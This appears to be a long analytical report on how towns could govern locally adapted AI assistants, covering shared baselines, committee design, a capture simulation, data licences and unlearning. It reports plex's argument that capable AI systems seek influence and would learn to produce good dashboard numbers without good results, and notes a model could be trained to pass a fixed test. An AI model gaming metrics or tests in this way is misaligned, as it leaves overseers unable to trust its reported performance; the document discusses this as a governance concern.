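With a pairwise correlation of 0.68, ten copies of one model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68)). Ten different models are equivalent to about 2.2. Explaining a zoning code is a different task from forecasting, but a town should still take only a little reassurance from nine neighbours getting the same answer with the same base model. A model from another family gives a better second opinion, and a planner who has read the code gives a better one than either.

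### Who stops a town that defects?

Tang's vision of many small kami, each loyal to its own community, does not settle what happens if one of them ignores the others' interests. In a conversation published as *Symbiogenesis vs. Convergent Consequentialism*, plex and Tang argued about whether such a world would be stable. Plex, who has worked in AI safety for about a decade, expects capable AI systems to seek more influence because influence helps with almost any goal. Tang hopes for something closer to symbiogenesis, the process in which separate organisms merge into a cooperative whole, as the ancestors of mitochondria did with the cells that absorbed them.

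Plex's main argument is that systems that spend resources on looking after people will gradually lose to competitors that don't, unless a common body punishes those competitors. A rule alone isn't enough, because each system will do as little as it can to comply. Tang accepted much of this and agreed that a well-governed community could lose to an aggressor nobody can punish.

Tang and Plex disagreed about whether a common body is necessary. Tang suggested that bounded systems, which have limited powers and a limited purpose, could become more profitable than unbounded ones, leading investors to see the unbounded ones as irresponsible. As a precedent, Tang cited Freon, an ozone-damaging refrigerant that manufacturers stopped making. Plex replied that Freon had reasonably good substitutes and was worth far less than AI, and that companies will earn more from systems with fewer limits. Tang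 answered that the substitutes weren't ready when the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out such chemicals, set a deadline that forced companies to develop them.

That is a good reply about the substitutes, but it weakens Tang's wider case, since the treaty was itself a common rule for everyone.

Plex also argued that defection is a matter of degree and is much easier to hide than to detect. Tang proposed public dashboards that would show when AI was harming a community, for instance by measuring polarisation. Plex thought these would help for a while, until the systems learned to produce good numbers without achieving good results.

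Tang argued that moral questions are easier to settle locally, and that communities can take conflicts up one level at a time without needing an authority at the top. Tang credits this idea to the political economist Elinor Ostrom. Plex found it plausible but worried that a series of sensible local decisions could lead to a terrible outcome. In a closing comment, plex still expected the world to need a general theory of alignment before it builds very powerful AI, but endorsed Tang's work on coordination as among the most useful approaches.

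Tang has continued to argue that nothing should stand above the local systems, telling the podcast Open Commons in July 2026 that there should be "just 8 million systems talking to one another". The model is the internet's end-to-end principle, under which the network connects people with different values and lets them decide what to build. But the internet also carries scams this way. In the same interview, Tang described how Taiwan dealt with fake investment advertisements. Platforms became jointly liable for victims' losses, and a foreign platform that ignored this could have its connections slowed by a further 1% each day. Citizens proposed these rules, but a national government had to enforce them. Tang cites official figures showing that the scams fell by more than 94%.

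Plex's argument is mostly about the dangers of superhuman AI, which a zoning assistant doesn't pose, but a milder version still applies to towns. Suppose several towns are competing for the same developer, and one adjusts its assistant to mention residents' right to object only when somebody asks. Every answer is accurate, but the town looks easier to build in, so its neighbours have a reason to copy it. Within a country, a legislature or court can stop this if somebody notices.

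### Keeping differences within bounds

One widely discussed design is a shared base model with removable local adapters, which makes local changes easy to undo but doesn't limit them. Peter and Devlin describe a proposal by the researcher Kush Varshney for a library of adapters, each trained on one community's preferences. They point out that he doesn't say where this would be unsuitable, and cite a concern that an adapter could reduce a community to a caricature.

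The limits on local variation have to come from a common set of facts and rights that no town may change. This set could include state law, official measurements, emergency advice and equal treatment of residents. It should be kept in shared documents and a filter outside the model, where local fine-tuning can't alter it.

Törnberg and colleagues point out that writing a common baseline for local models involves political choices, such as which groups it represents and when it protects a minority from the majority. This is a good reason to keep the baseline short. If it covers only matters with an official answer or an existing legal right, legislatures and courts have already made most of those choices.

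Towns that train on residents' ratings could also pool some of them. In a smaller experiment, Törnberg and colleagues replaced part of each model's partisan feedback with feedback from the whole population:

| Share of feedback from the whole population | Questions on which the two models differed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

The experiment used a very small model and ran each condition only once, so the exact numbers may not carry over. Pooling all the ratings would defeat the purpose of having a local model. Towns could instead pool ratings on subjects they share, such as state benefits, and keep ratings on local matters separate.

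An independent body could check whether every town's assistant still meets the shared minimum standard by asking them all the same questions each month and publishing the answers. It should change the questions regularly, because plex's objection to dashboards applies here too, and a town could train its model to pass a fixed test.

The last design is translation between communities, including ones that speak the same language. Tang told plex that AI can already turn "climate justice" into "creation care", a phrase some religious conservatives prefer, and back again. Such translation might help two towns see that they want similar things. But if models change the meaning of an essay while correcting its grammar, they could easily change the meaning of what a community says while translating it. The people whose views the model is translating should approve the new wording before anyone else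 sees it.

### Two towns and a river

Suppose the town of Highfield lies a few miles upstream of the town of Lowbridge. Highfield has a dairy that employs 90 people and releases treated waste into the river, and Lowbridge has a swimming beach. The state tests the water every week at a bridge between the towns, and considers it safe for swimming if it has fewer than 200 bacteria per 100 millilitres. Next month the state will hold a hearing on whether to renew the dairy's permit. The towns use the same base model, each with its own adapter and documents, and someone asks both towns' models the same questions.

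| Question | Highfield's assistant | Lowbridge's assistant | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did Tuesday's test find, and can I swim? | 160, so yes | 260, so no | Highfield's is wrong. The state's report gives 260 |
| What caused the bacteria? | Geese | The dairy | Both are wrong to be certain, because the state is still investigating |
| Who can speak at the hearing? | Highfield residents | Anyone who lives along the river | Highfield's is wrong. State law lets both towns' residents speak |
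| Can I water my garden from the river? | On any day | Only at weekends | Legitimate, because the towns have different bylaws |
| What is the hearing about? | The 90 jobs, then the beach | The beach, then the 90 jobs | Legitimate, as long as both explain each side properly |
| Should the state renew the permit? | Yes | No | The towns may disagree, but each assistant should present both cases |

Highfield can find the source of its two errors by switching off the adapter and asking the same questions with the same documents. The answer about swimming is still 160, so the adapter didn't cause that error. The assistant retrieved last month's report, and linking both towns to the state's live results fixes the problem. The answer about the hearing becomes correct without the adapter. Highfield's training examples were all about its own planning board, where only residents may speak, and the model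 applied that rule to a state hearing. The town needs to add examples of state hearings and retrain the adapter. Until then, it can run the assistant without the adapter.

Slant would be harder to catch, because Highfield's assistant could mention the beach in half a sentence and describe the jobs in three paragraphs without making a false statement. As at the planning hearing, people from each side could check the paragraph about their own concern, and both assistants could then use the same two paragraphs, in either order.

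If Highfield refused to correct its answer about the hearing, Lowbridge could complain to the state, which could notify Highfield's residents itself or postpone the hearing. If the two towns were in different countries, they would need a treaty or a joint river commission instead.

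## Who controls the model after launch?

Highfield can correct its assistant's answer about the hearing by switching off the adapter, but only if somebody has the authority to do it. Decisions like this keep coming up while the model is running, and a town can assign each one to a different body.

| Decision | Example | Who might make it |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the rules | Residents want the assistant to mention a project's effect on rents | A board of residents, with the council's approval for major changes |
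| Approve an update | Staff have retrained the adapter | Staff, if it passes tests the board has chosen |
| Hear complaints | A tenant got the wrong deadline for an appeal | Staff, then someone outside their department |
| Change the base model | A better model comes out | The council, or a cooperative of towns that share the model |
| Switch it off | The assistant tells people to break the law | Staff immediately, then the board or council for good |

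Every option has a weakness. A council is elected and controls the budget, but it meets too rarely to deal with an emergency and has its own projects to defend. Staff can act within minutes but would be judging their own work. A resident board is more independent but has less technical knowledge. In a cooperative of ten towns, nine could vote to change the base model and leave the tenth with an adapter that no longer works. A vendor that hosts a closed model can change it regardless of what the town wants, unless the contract requires notice and continued access to the old version.

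New York could have shut down its business chatbot as soon as reporters found it giving illegal advice. The administration promised improvements instead, and nobody seems to have had a duty to consider a shutdown. The Markup reports that a member of the next mayor's transition team saw the coverage and suggested the bot as a possible budget cut. The bot had cost around half a million dollars, and the city had a $12 billion budget gap. Whether to shut it down therefore depended on an election and a search for savings.

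### Rules that record disagreement

For amending the rules, the most detailed proposal is *Living constitutions*, in which Beltoft and colleagues design a process for a Danish national model. Any participant could propose a rule or contest an existing one, and a joint committee of citizens and the model's developers would decide. Commitments based on human rights and democratic values would stay relatively fixed, while everyday rules would remain open to revision. They want the document to have five properties:

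- **Iterative.** People revise it through a defined procedure, and nobody edits it silently.
- **Modular.** It has separate sections, so a town can rewrite its rules on planning disputes without reopening those on emergencies.
- **Justifiable.** Each rule comes with its source and the reason for including it, so people can challenge either.
- **Positional.** It identifies its authors and the people they wrote it for.
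- **Legitimate.** Representatives of everyone affected take part in writing it, and the authors genuinely take their views into account.

Beltoft and colleagues think Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude does worse on some of these than the 2023 version. The 2023 version was a list of separate rules, many from outside sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The values in the 2026 version form a connected hierarchy, so a town that wanted to adapt it would have to accept most of it or rewrite it heavily.

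The committee would also give every rule one of three statuses. A rule is settled if nobody has a material objection after deliberation, such as a rule that the assistant must quote the official height limit. It is contested if people still disagree in good faith, for example about whether future tenants count as a side in the dispute over the four-storey building. The document would then contain the main version and at least one minority version, with equal standing and a note of who proposed each and why. A rule is underdetermined if the committee deliberately leaves a question open until somebody knows the circumstances. One such question is which privacy law applies when a person in another state uses the assistant.

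Contested status has to be hard to get, or the committee could use it to avoid every difficult decision. Whoever asks for it must show that the disagreement persists after an informed discussion, is shared by a group, not just a few individuals, and concerns values. An argument about whether the building would shade a playground wouldn't qualify, because measurement could settle it.

Minority versions give the next revision a draft to start from and avoid implying an agreement that doesn't exist. They also make it easier to detect capture, meaning that one group has taken over the process. For example, anyone could see if renters' proposals ended up as the minority version at every review for six years.

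Beltoft and colleagues want the committee to draft both versions, because they expect a separate body to write the minority's version badly. But a committee dominated by homeowners could also write the renters' version badly, so the renters should have to approve it.

A model can't follow two conflicting rules at once. The proposal leaves whoever trains or deploys the model to decide how it handles a conflict. They could have it present both positions, use the main version by default, or refer the question to a person. For a planning hearing, presenting both positions is the obvious choice.

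Somebody also has to choose the first committee and its voting rules before any committee exists to approve them. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge this problem but don't solve it. A town could partly solve it by having the elected council adopt the governance process as an ordinance with a review date.

### Can bad actors take over?

Beltoft and colleagues tested the process with a simulation in which software agents followed fixed probabilities. The simulation involved no real people and no language model.

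1. The simulation creates 1,000 citizens, some of them bad actors, and a committee of 50. Developers hold 25 seats and a lottery among the citizens fills the rest. The same members serve for all 100 rounds.
2. In each round, 20 citizens propose a rule. Each rule has a hidden label, harmful or harmless. Honest citizens propose a harmful one 5% of the time by mistake.
3. Another 5% of citizens review existing rules and can claim that one is contested.
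4. The committee deals with up to 20 proposals and claims, and the rest wait in a queue.
5. Honest members judge a proposal correctly 85% of the time, while bad ones vote the wrong way 95% of the time. A proposal passes with half the votes.

In a capture attack, bad actors propose harmful rules 90% of the time. In a dilution attack, they propose mostly harmless rules but flood the committee with false claims of disagreement. A run passes if at least 90% of the adopted rules are harmless, and the process counts as robust if at least 95% of runs pass.

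It withstood capture with up to 55% bad actors, dilution with up to 80%, and an even mix of the two with up to 65%. The failures under capture began abruptly. With 60% bad actors, the median run still had 98% harmless rules, but 27% of the runs failed, probably because the lottery sometimes seats an unusually large number of bad actors, who then stay for the whole run. A real town could replace a third of its committee each year.

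Dilution caused harm mainly through delay. Averaged over all levels of bad actors, 2,737 items were still waiting at the end, compared with 444 under capture, and only 40% of harmless proposals were added to the document. But even with no bad actors, the queue reached 465. The committee receives 20 proposals a round and can handle only 20 items, so every claim of disagreement adds to the backlog. A town could hold more meetings or limit how many claims each person can file.

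### The assumption about developers

The headline figure of 55% depends on an assumption that all 25 developers are honest. The paper's probabilities show why this matters so much. The expected number of votes for a harmful rule is

0.15 × honest members + 0.95 × bad members = 7.5 + 0.8 × bad members

The rule needs 25 votes, so it will usually pass once the committee has 22 bad members. The table applies this formula to a town where 75% of citizens are bad actors. The last column gives the median alignment (the share of adopted rules that are harmless) across all simulation runs with 75% or more bad actors and a mix of attacks.

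| Developers' share of seats | Bad members | Expected votes for a harmful rule | Median alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38 | 38 | 0.00 |
| 25% | 28 | 30 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 19 | 23 | 0.58 |
| 75% | 9 | 15 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 0 | 8 | 1.00 |

If developers hold three-quarters of the seats, there are too few citizens to supply 22 bad members, so the seat allocation itself makes the process safe. Beltoft and colleagues accept that this reduces citizens' power. The arrangement would count as placation on Arnstein's ladder, because the developers could outvote all the citizens on the committee combined.

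The same formula gives a different result for a town that doesn't trust its vendor. If the 25 developers are the bad actors and every citizen is honest, a harmful rule gets 27.5 votes on average and usually passes. The developers' seats, which protect the town from its residents, would then give the vendor control. Replacing the developers with city officials doesn't help if residents distrust the officials.

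A town in this position should avoid giving any one group 22 of the 50 seats. It could fill about a third of the seats by lottery, let community organisations choose another third, and have the council appoint the rest. Even if everyone in one group were bad, a harmful rule would get only about 21 votes. The vendor could attend and answer questions without voting. This arrangement would still fail if two groups worked together.

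A group could also require more than a simple majority. Lerman (2026), in *Toward a Framework & Evidence for Innovation in Co-Governance*, suggests a supermajority or consensus for groups with very different perspectives, so that a powerful bloc can't ignore a weaker one. With a two-thirds requirement, it would take 34 bad members to pass harmful rules, but only 11 to block most harmless ones. That may be a good tradeoff for adding a rule, but switching off a dangerous model should take fewer votes than keeping it on.

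These numbers shouldn't be treated as safety margins for a real town. The simulation leaves out the coordination that would occur among real bad actors. More importantly, every simulated rule has a hidden correct label, either harmful or harmless. In the zoning dispute, homeowners and renters might each label the other side's rule as harmful, and there is no correct label to show who is right.

### Advice that nobody has to follow

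Beltoft and colleagues found no way to stop the committee from ignoring citizens' proposals. They call this participation washing and can only urge developers to take contributions seriously.

This can happen even when officials listen, as it did in Amsterdam with an algorithm called Smart Check. Smart Check was a scoring system, not a language model, and helped staff decide which applications for social assistance to investigate. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the developers presented it in late 2021 to the city's participation council, a body of up to 15 citizens and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022, the council advised the city to stop. It objected to treating age as a sign of fraud, to using so much personal data to catch a few irregularities, and to the lack of democratic control.

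The developers removed variables that might lead to discrimination and ran a pilot anyway, from April to August 2023. The new method produced fewer false positives than the old one, but the evaluation could not show whether it discriminated. An outside expert then advised ending the project. The responsible alderman stopped it in November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April. By 2024 the participation council no longer existed.

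According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the residents played a crucial role. Their advice improved the algorithm, but they could not prevent the pilot. Another 20 months passed before someone with the authority to stop the project did so, partly for reasons the residents had already given.

One remedy, which Data & Society suggests for translation tools, is to make the pilot end unless residents renew it. A board drawn from the language group would receive training, help choose which services to test, and have to reauthorise the pilot at regular intervals. The city couldn't continue by ignoring an unhappy board, because the pilot would end without the board's approval.

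Such a board is hard to find in operation. San Francisco's language-access office plans a three-month test of translation and interpretation tools this fall or winter, and its manager described the plan to the city's Immigrant Rights Commission in August. The slides in *Language Access Updates* (De Carolis, 2026) present the plan as an update and set out how the city will choose vendors, but they don't mention a vote by the commission. Boston pays organisations to check translations, but their role is the narrower one of assuring quality.

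The closest working example may be Oakland, California's review of police surveillance technology. City staff must report in writing on each approved tool every year. A citizens' commission then recommends that the city keep using the tool, stop, or change its policy (Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission, 2026), and the elected council decides. In June 2026, the commission voted 5–0 in favour of the police's automated licence-plate readers, but asked the department to report the following year on whether sharing the data with two other city offices had been effective.

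Oakland's system shows that a city can keep up a yearly review, but it is weaker evidence that the review changes much, because the commission only advises. In comments to the City of Oakland, residents complained that the council was considering a contract for Flock cameras in December 2025 even though the commission had rejected it in October. The yearly decision can also become a formality. In 2026 the police department used a single resolution to ask the council to accept the reports on eight technologies, from drones to DNA analysis, and to decide whether to keep using each one.

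For a Cape Verdean Creole translation model, a board could vote every six months on whether to renew the pilot, after reviewing complaints and a sample of translations graded by Creole speakers. If the board voted no, the city would have to go back to human translators, so it needs a separate budget for them. Without that budget, ending the pilot would leave Creole speakers with no translation, and the board would probably feel obliged to renew even a bad model.

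### Who turns up?

A board with real power can still fail if few people take part. The simulation assumes that 2% of citizens propose rules and 5% review them in every round, and that they never lose interest. Jobs and children limit the time real residents can give, and CIP's groups often stopped using even the chatbots they had written rules for.

Low turnout also makes capture easier. If a hostile group made up 10% of a town, but its members were ten times as likely as other residents to volunteer, they would be about 53% of the volunteers. That is close to the point where the simulated process started to fail.

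Lerman recommends offering stipends, childcare, food and travel money to help people attend. She also wants officials to report back on which suggestions they adopted and why they rejected the others, since people who see no result may leave more cynical than they arrived. These are sensible remedies, but Lerman says there is little rigorous evidence that such projects consistently increase trust or improve policy. Payment may have helped the Hula translators, but nobody tested that. A town could test whether payment raises attendance by offering $50 to a random half of the people it invites and comparing how many from each half attend.

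Having more volunteers wouldn't necessarily make the group more representative. Lerman cites research showing that people who attend zoning hearings tend to be older, whiter and wealthier than their neighbours. This could skew a locally governed model in two ways, because the same people might write both its rules and the comments used to train it.

The usual remedy is to choose members by lottery. Fort Collins provides some evidence for this, since a plan proposed by randomly selected residents won a citywide vote. But people can decline an invitation, and a small panel can miss a minority by chance. If renters are 10% of a town, a random panel of 20 has a 12% chance of including none and a 39% chance of including at most one. The town can reserve seats for renters. It can also let them meet separately first, which Lerman says helps disadvantaged groups speak freely and work out what they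 have in common.

### Who controls the data?

People who contribute data can use a licence to keep some control without sitting on a board. The best-known example comes from Te Hiku Media, a Māori media organisation that belongs to five tribes in the far north of New Zealand. It has recorded speakers of the Māori language for more than 30 years and has built speech-recognition tools from its archive. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* reports that the models use only material contributed with full consent.

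Te Hiku Media calls its terms the Kaitiakitanga licence, after a Māori word for guardianship. In *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022), it describes itself as the data's caretaker rather than its owner. It doesn't release the data openly, decides on requests according to Māori custom, and says any benefit should go back to the source of the data. The *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* extends this guardianship to models trained on the data and to tools built from those models. Covering models matters because someone who has the model may no longer need the recordings.

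Anyone who wants to use the API must sign a binding agreement. It forbids using the tools for surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data or building collections of Māori text (Kukutai, 2024, *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*). Without the ban on collections, a company could transcribe thousands of hours of speech and train a competing model on the transcripts.

Te Hiku could in principle sue a user who broke the agreement, and because it hosts the API, it can refuse them further access. Its position is much weaker against someone who never signed the agreement. Kukutai notes that New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act doesn't recognise collective privacy rights. It would also be difficult to prove that a company trained a secret model on particular recordings.

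Some African language groups want to share their data more widely but ask more of users in rich countries. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL) lets people in developing countries use a dataset if they credit the source and share what they make on the same terms. Before they start, users in high-income countries must also provide a benefit chosen by the data's provider, such as money, computing or training. Tarkowski (2026) reports in *NOODL* that the only dataset to use the licence so far is a collection of speech in Dholuo, a Kenyan language with five million speakers. People who had helped create the dataset chose the licence in workshops.

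Tarkowski doubts that communities can enforce the benefit-sharing rule, because somebody would have to monitor what users do with the data. The rule also relies awkwardly on the World Bank's income categories. China isn't classified as high-income, so a Chinese AI company owes nothing extra, while a small European university owes more. A related licence, Esethu, distinguishes between Africa and everywhere else.

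A town that collects Creole translations could let local schools and charities download them under a written agreement, and offer everyone else the finished translator through an API. The speakers' board would decide who can download the translations. The town would lose some of the benefits of openness, since outside researchers would need permission to check the data for errors.

### Taking data back out

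A licence can stop future use, but it can't remove what a model has already learned. If a woman lets a town train a model on her account of an eviction and later changes her mind, deleting the file won't change the model's weights.

Researchers call the removal of training data "machine unlearning". Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that people use the term too loosely. They define it as producing a model that is at least approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without the withdrawn data. Many methods only stop the model from repeating the material, which often reappears when someone rewords the question, asks it in another language, or fine-tunes the model a little more. Compressing the model to run on cheaper hardware, which towns are especially likely to do, often has the same effect.

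The reliable method is to retrain without the data, which *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes as prohibitively expensive for models with billions of weights. But if a town trained only an adapter, and the base model never contained the woman's story, the town can delete the adapter, remove her story from the examples and train a new adapter. At $6 per GPU-hour, a training run like IrregularChat's would cost about $20. The safety tests from the minimum plan would cost another $2,200, so it makes sense to collect withdrawals and retrain every few months. If a case is urgent, the town can switch off the adapter until the next retraining.

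The town would also have to remove any training examples generated with the old adapter, since those might repeat her story. Retraining changes only the town's own copy, so if the town has published the adapter, other people may keep using the old version indefinitely. She should know that before she agrees to contribute.
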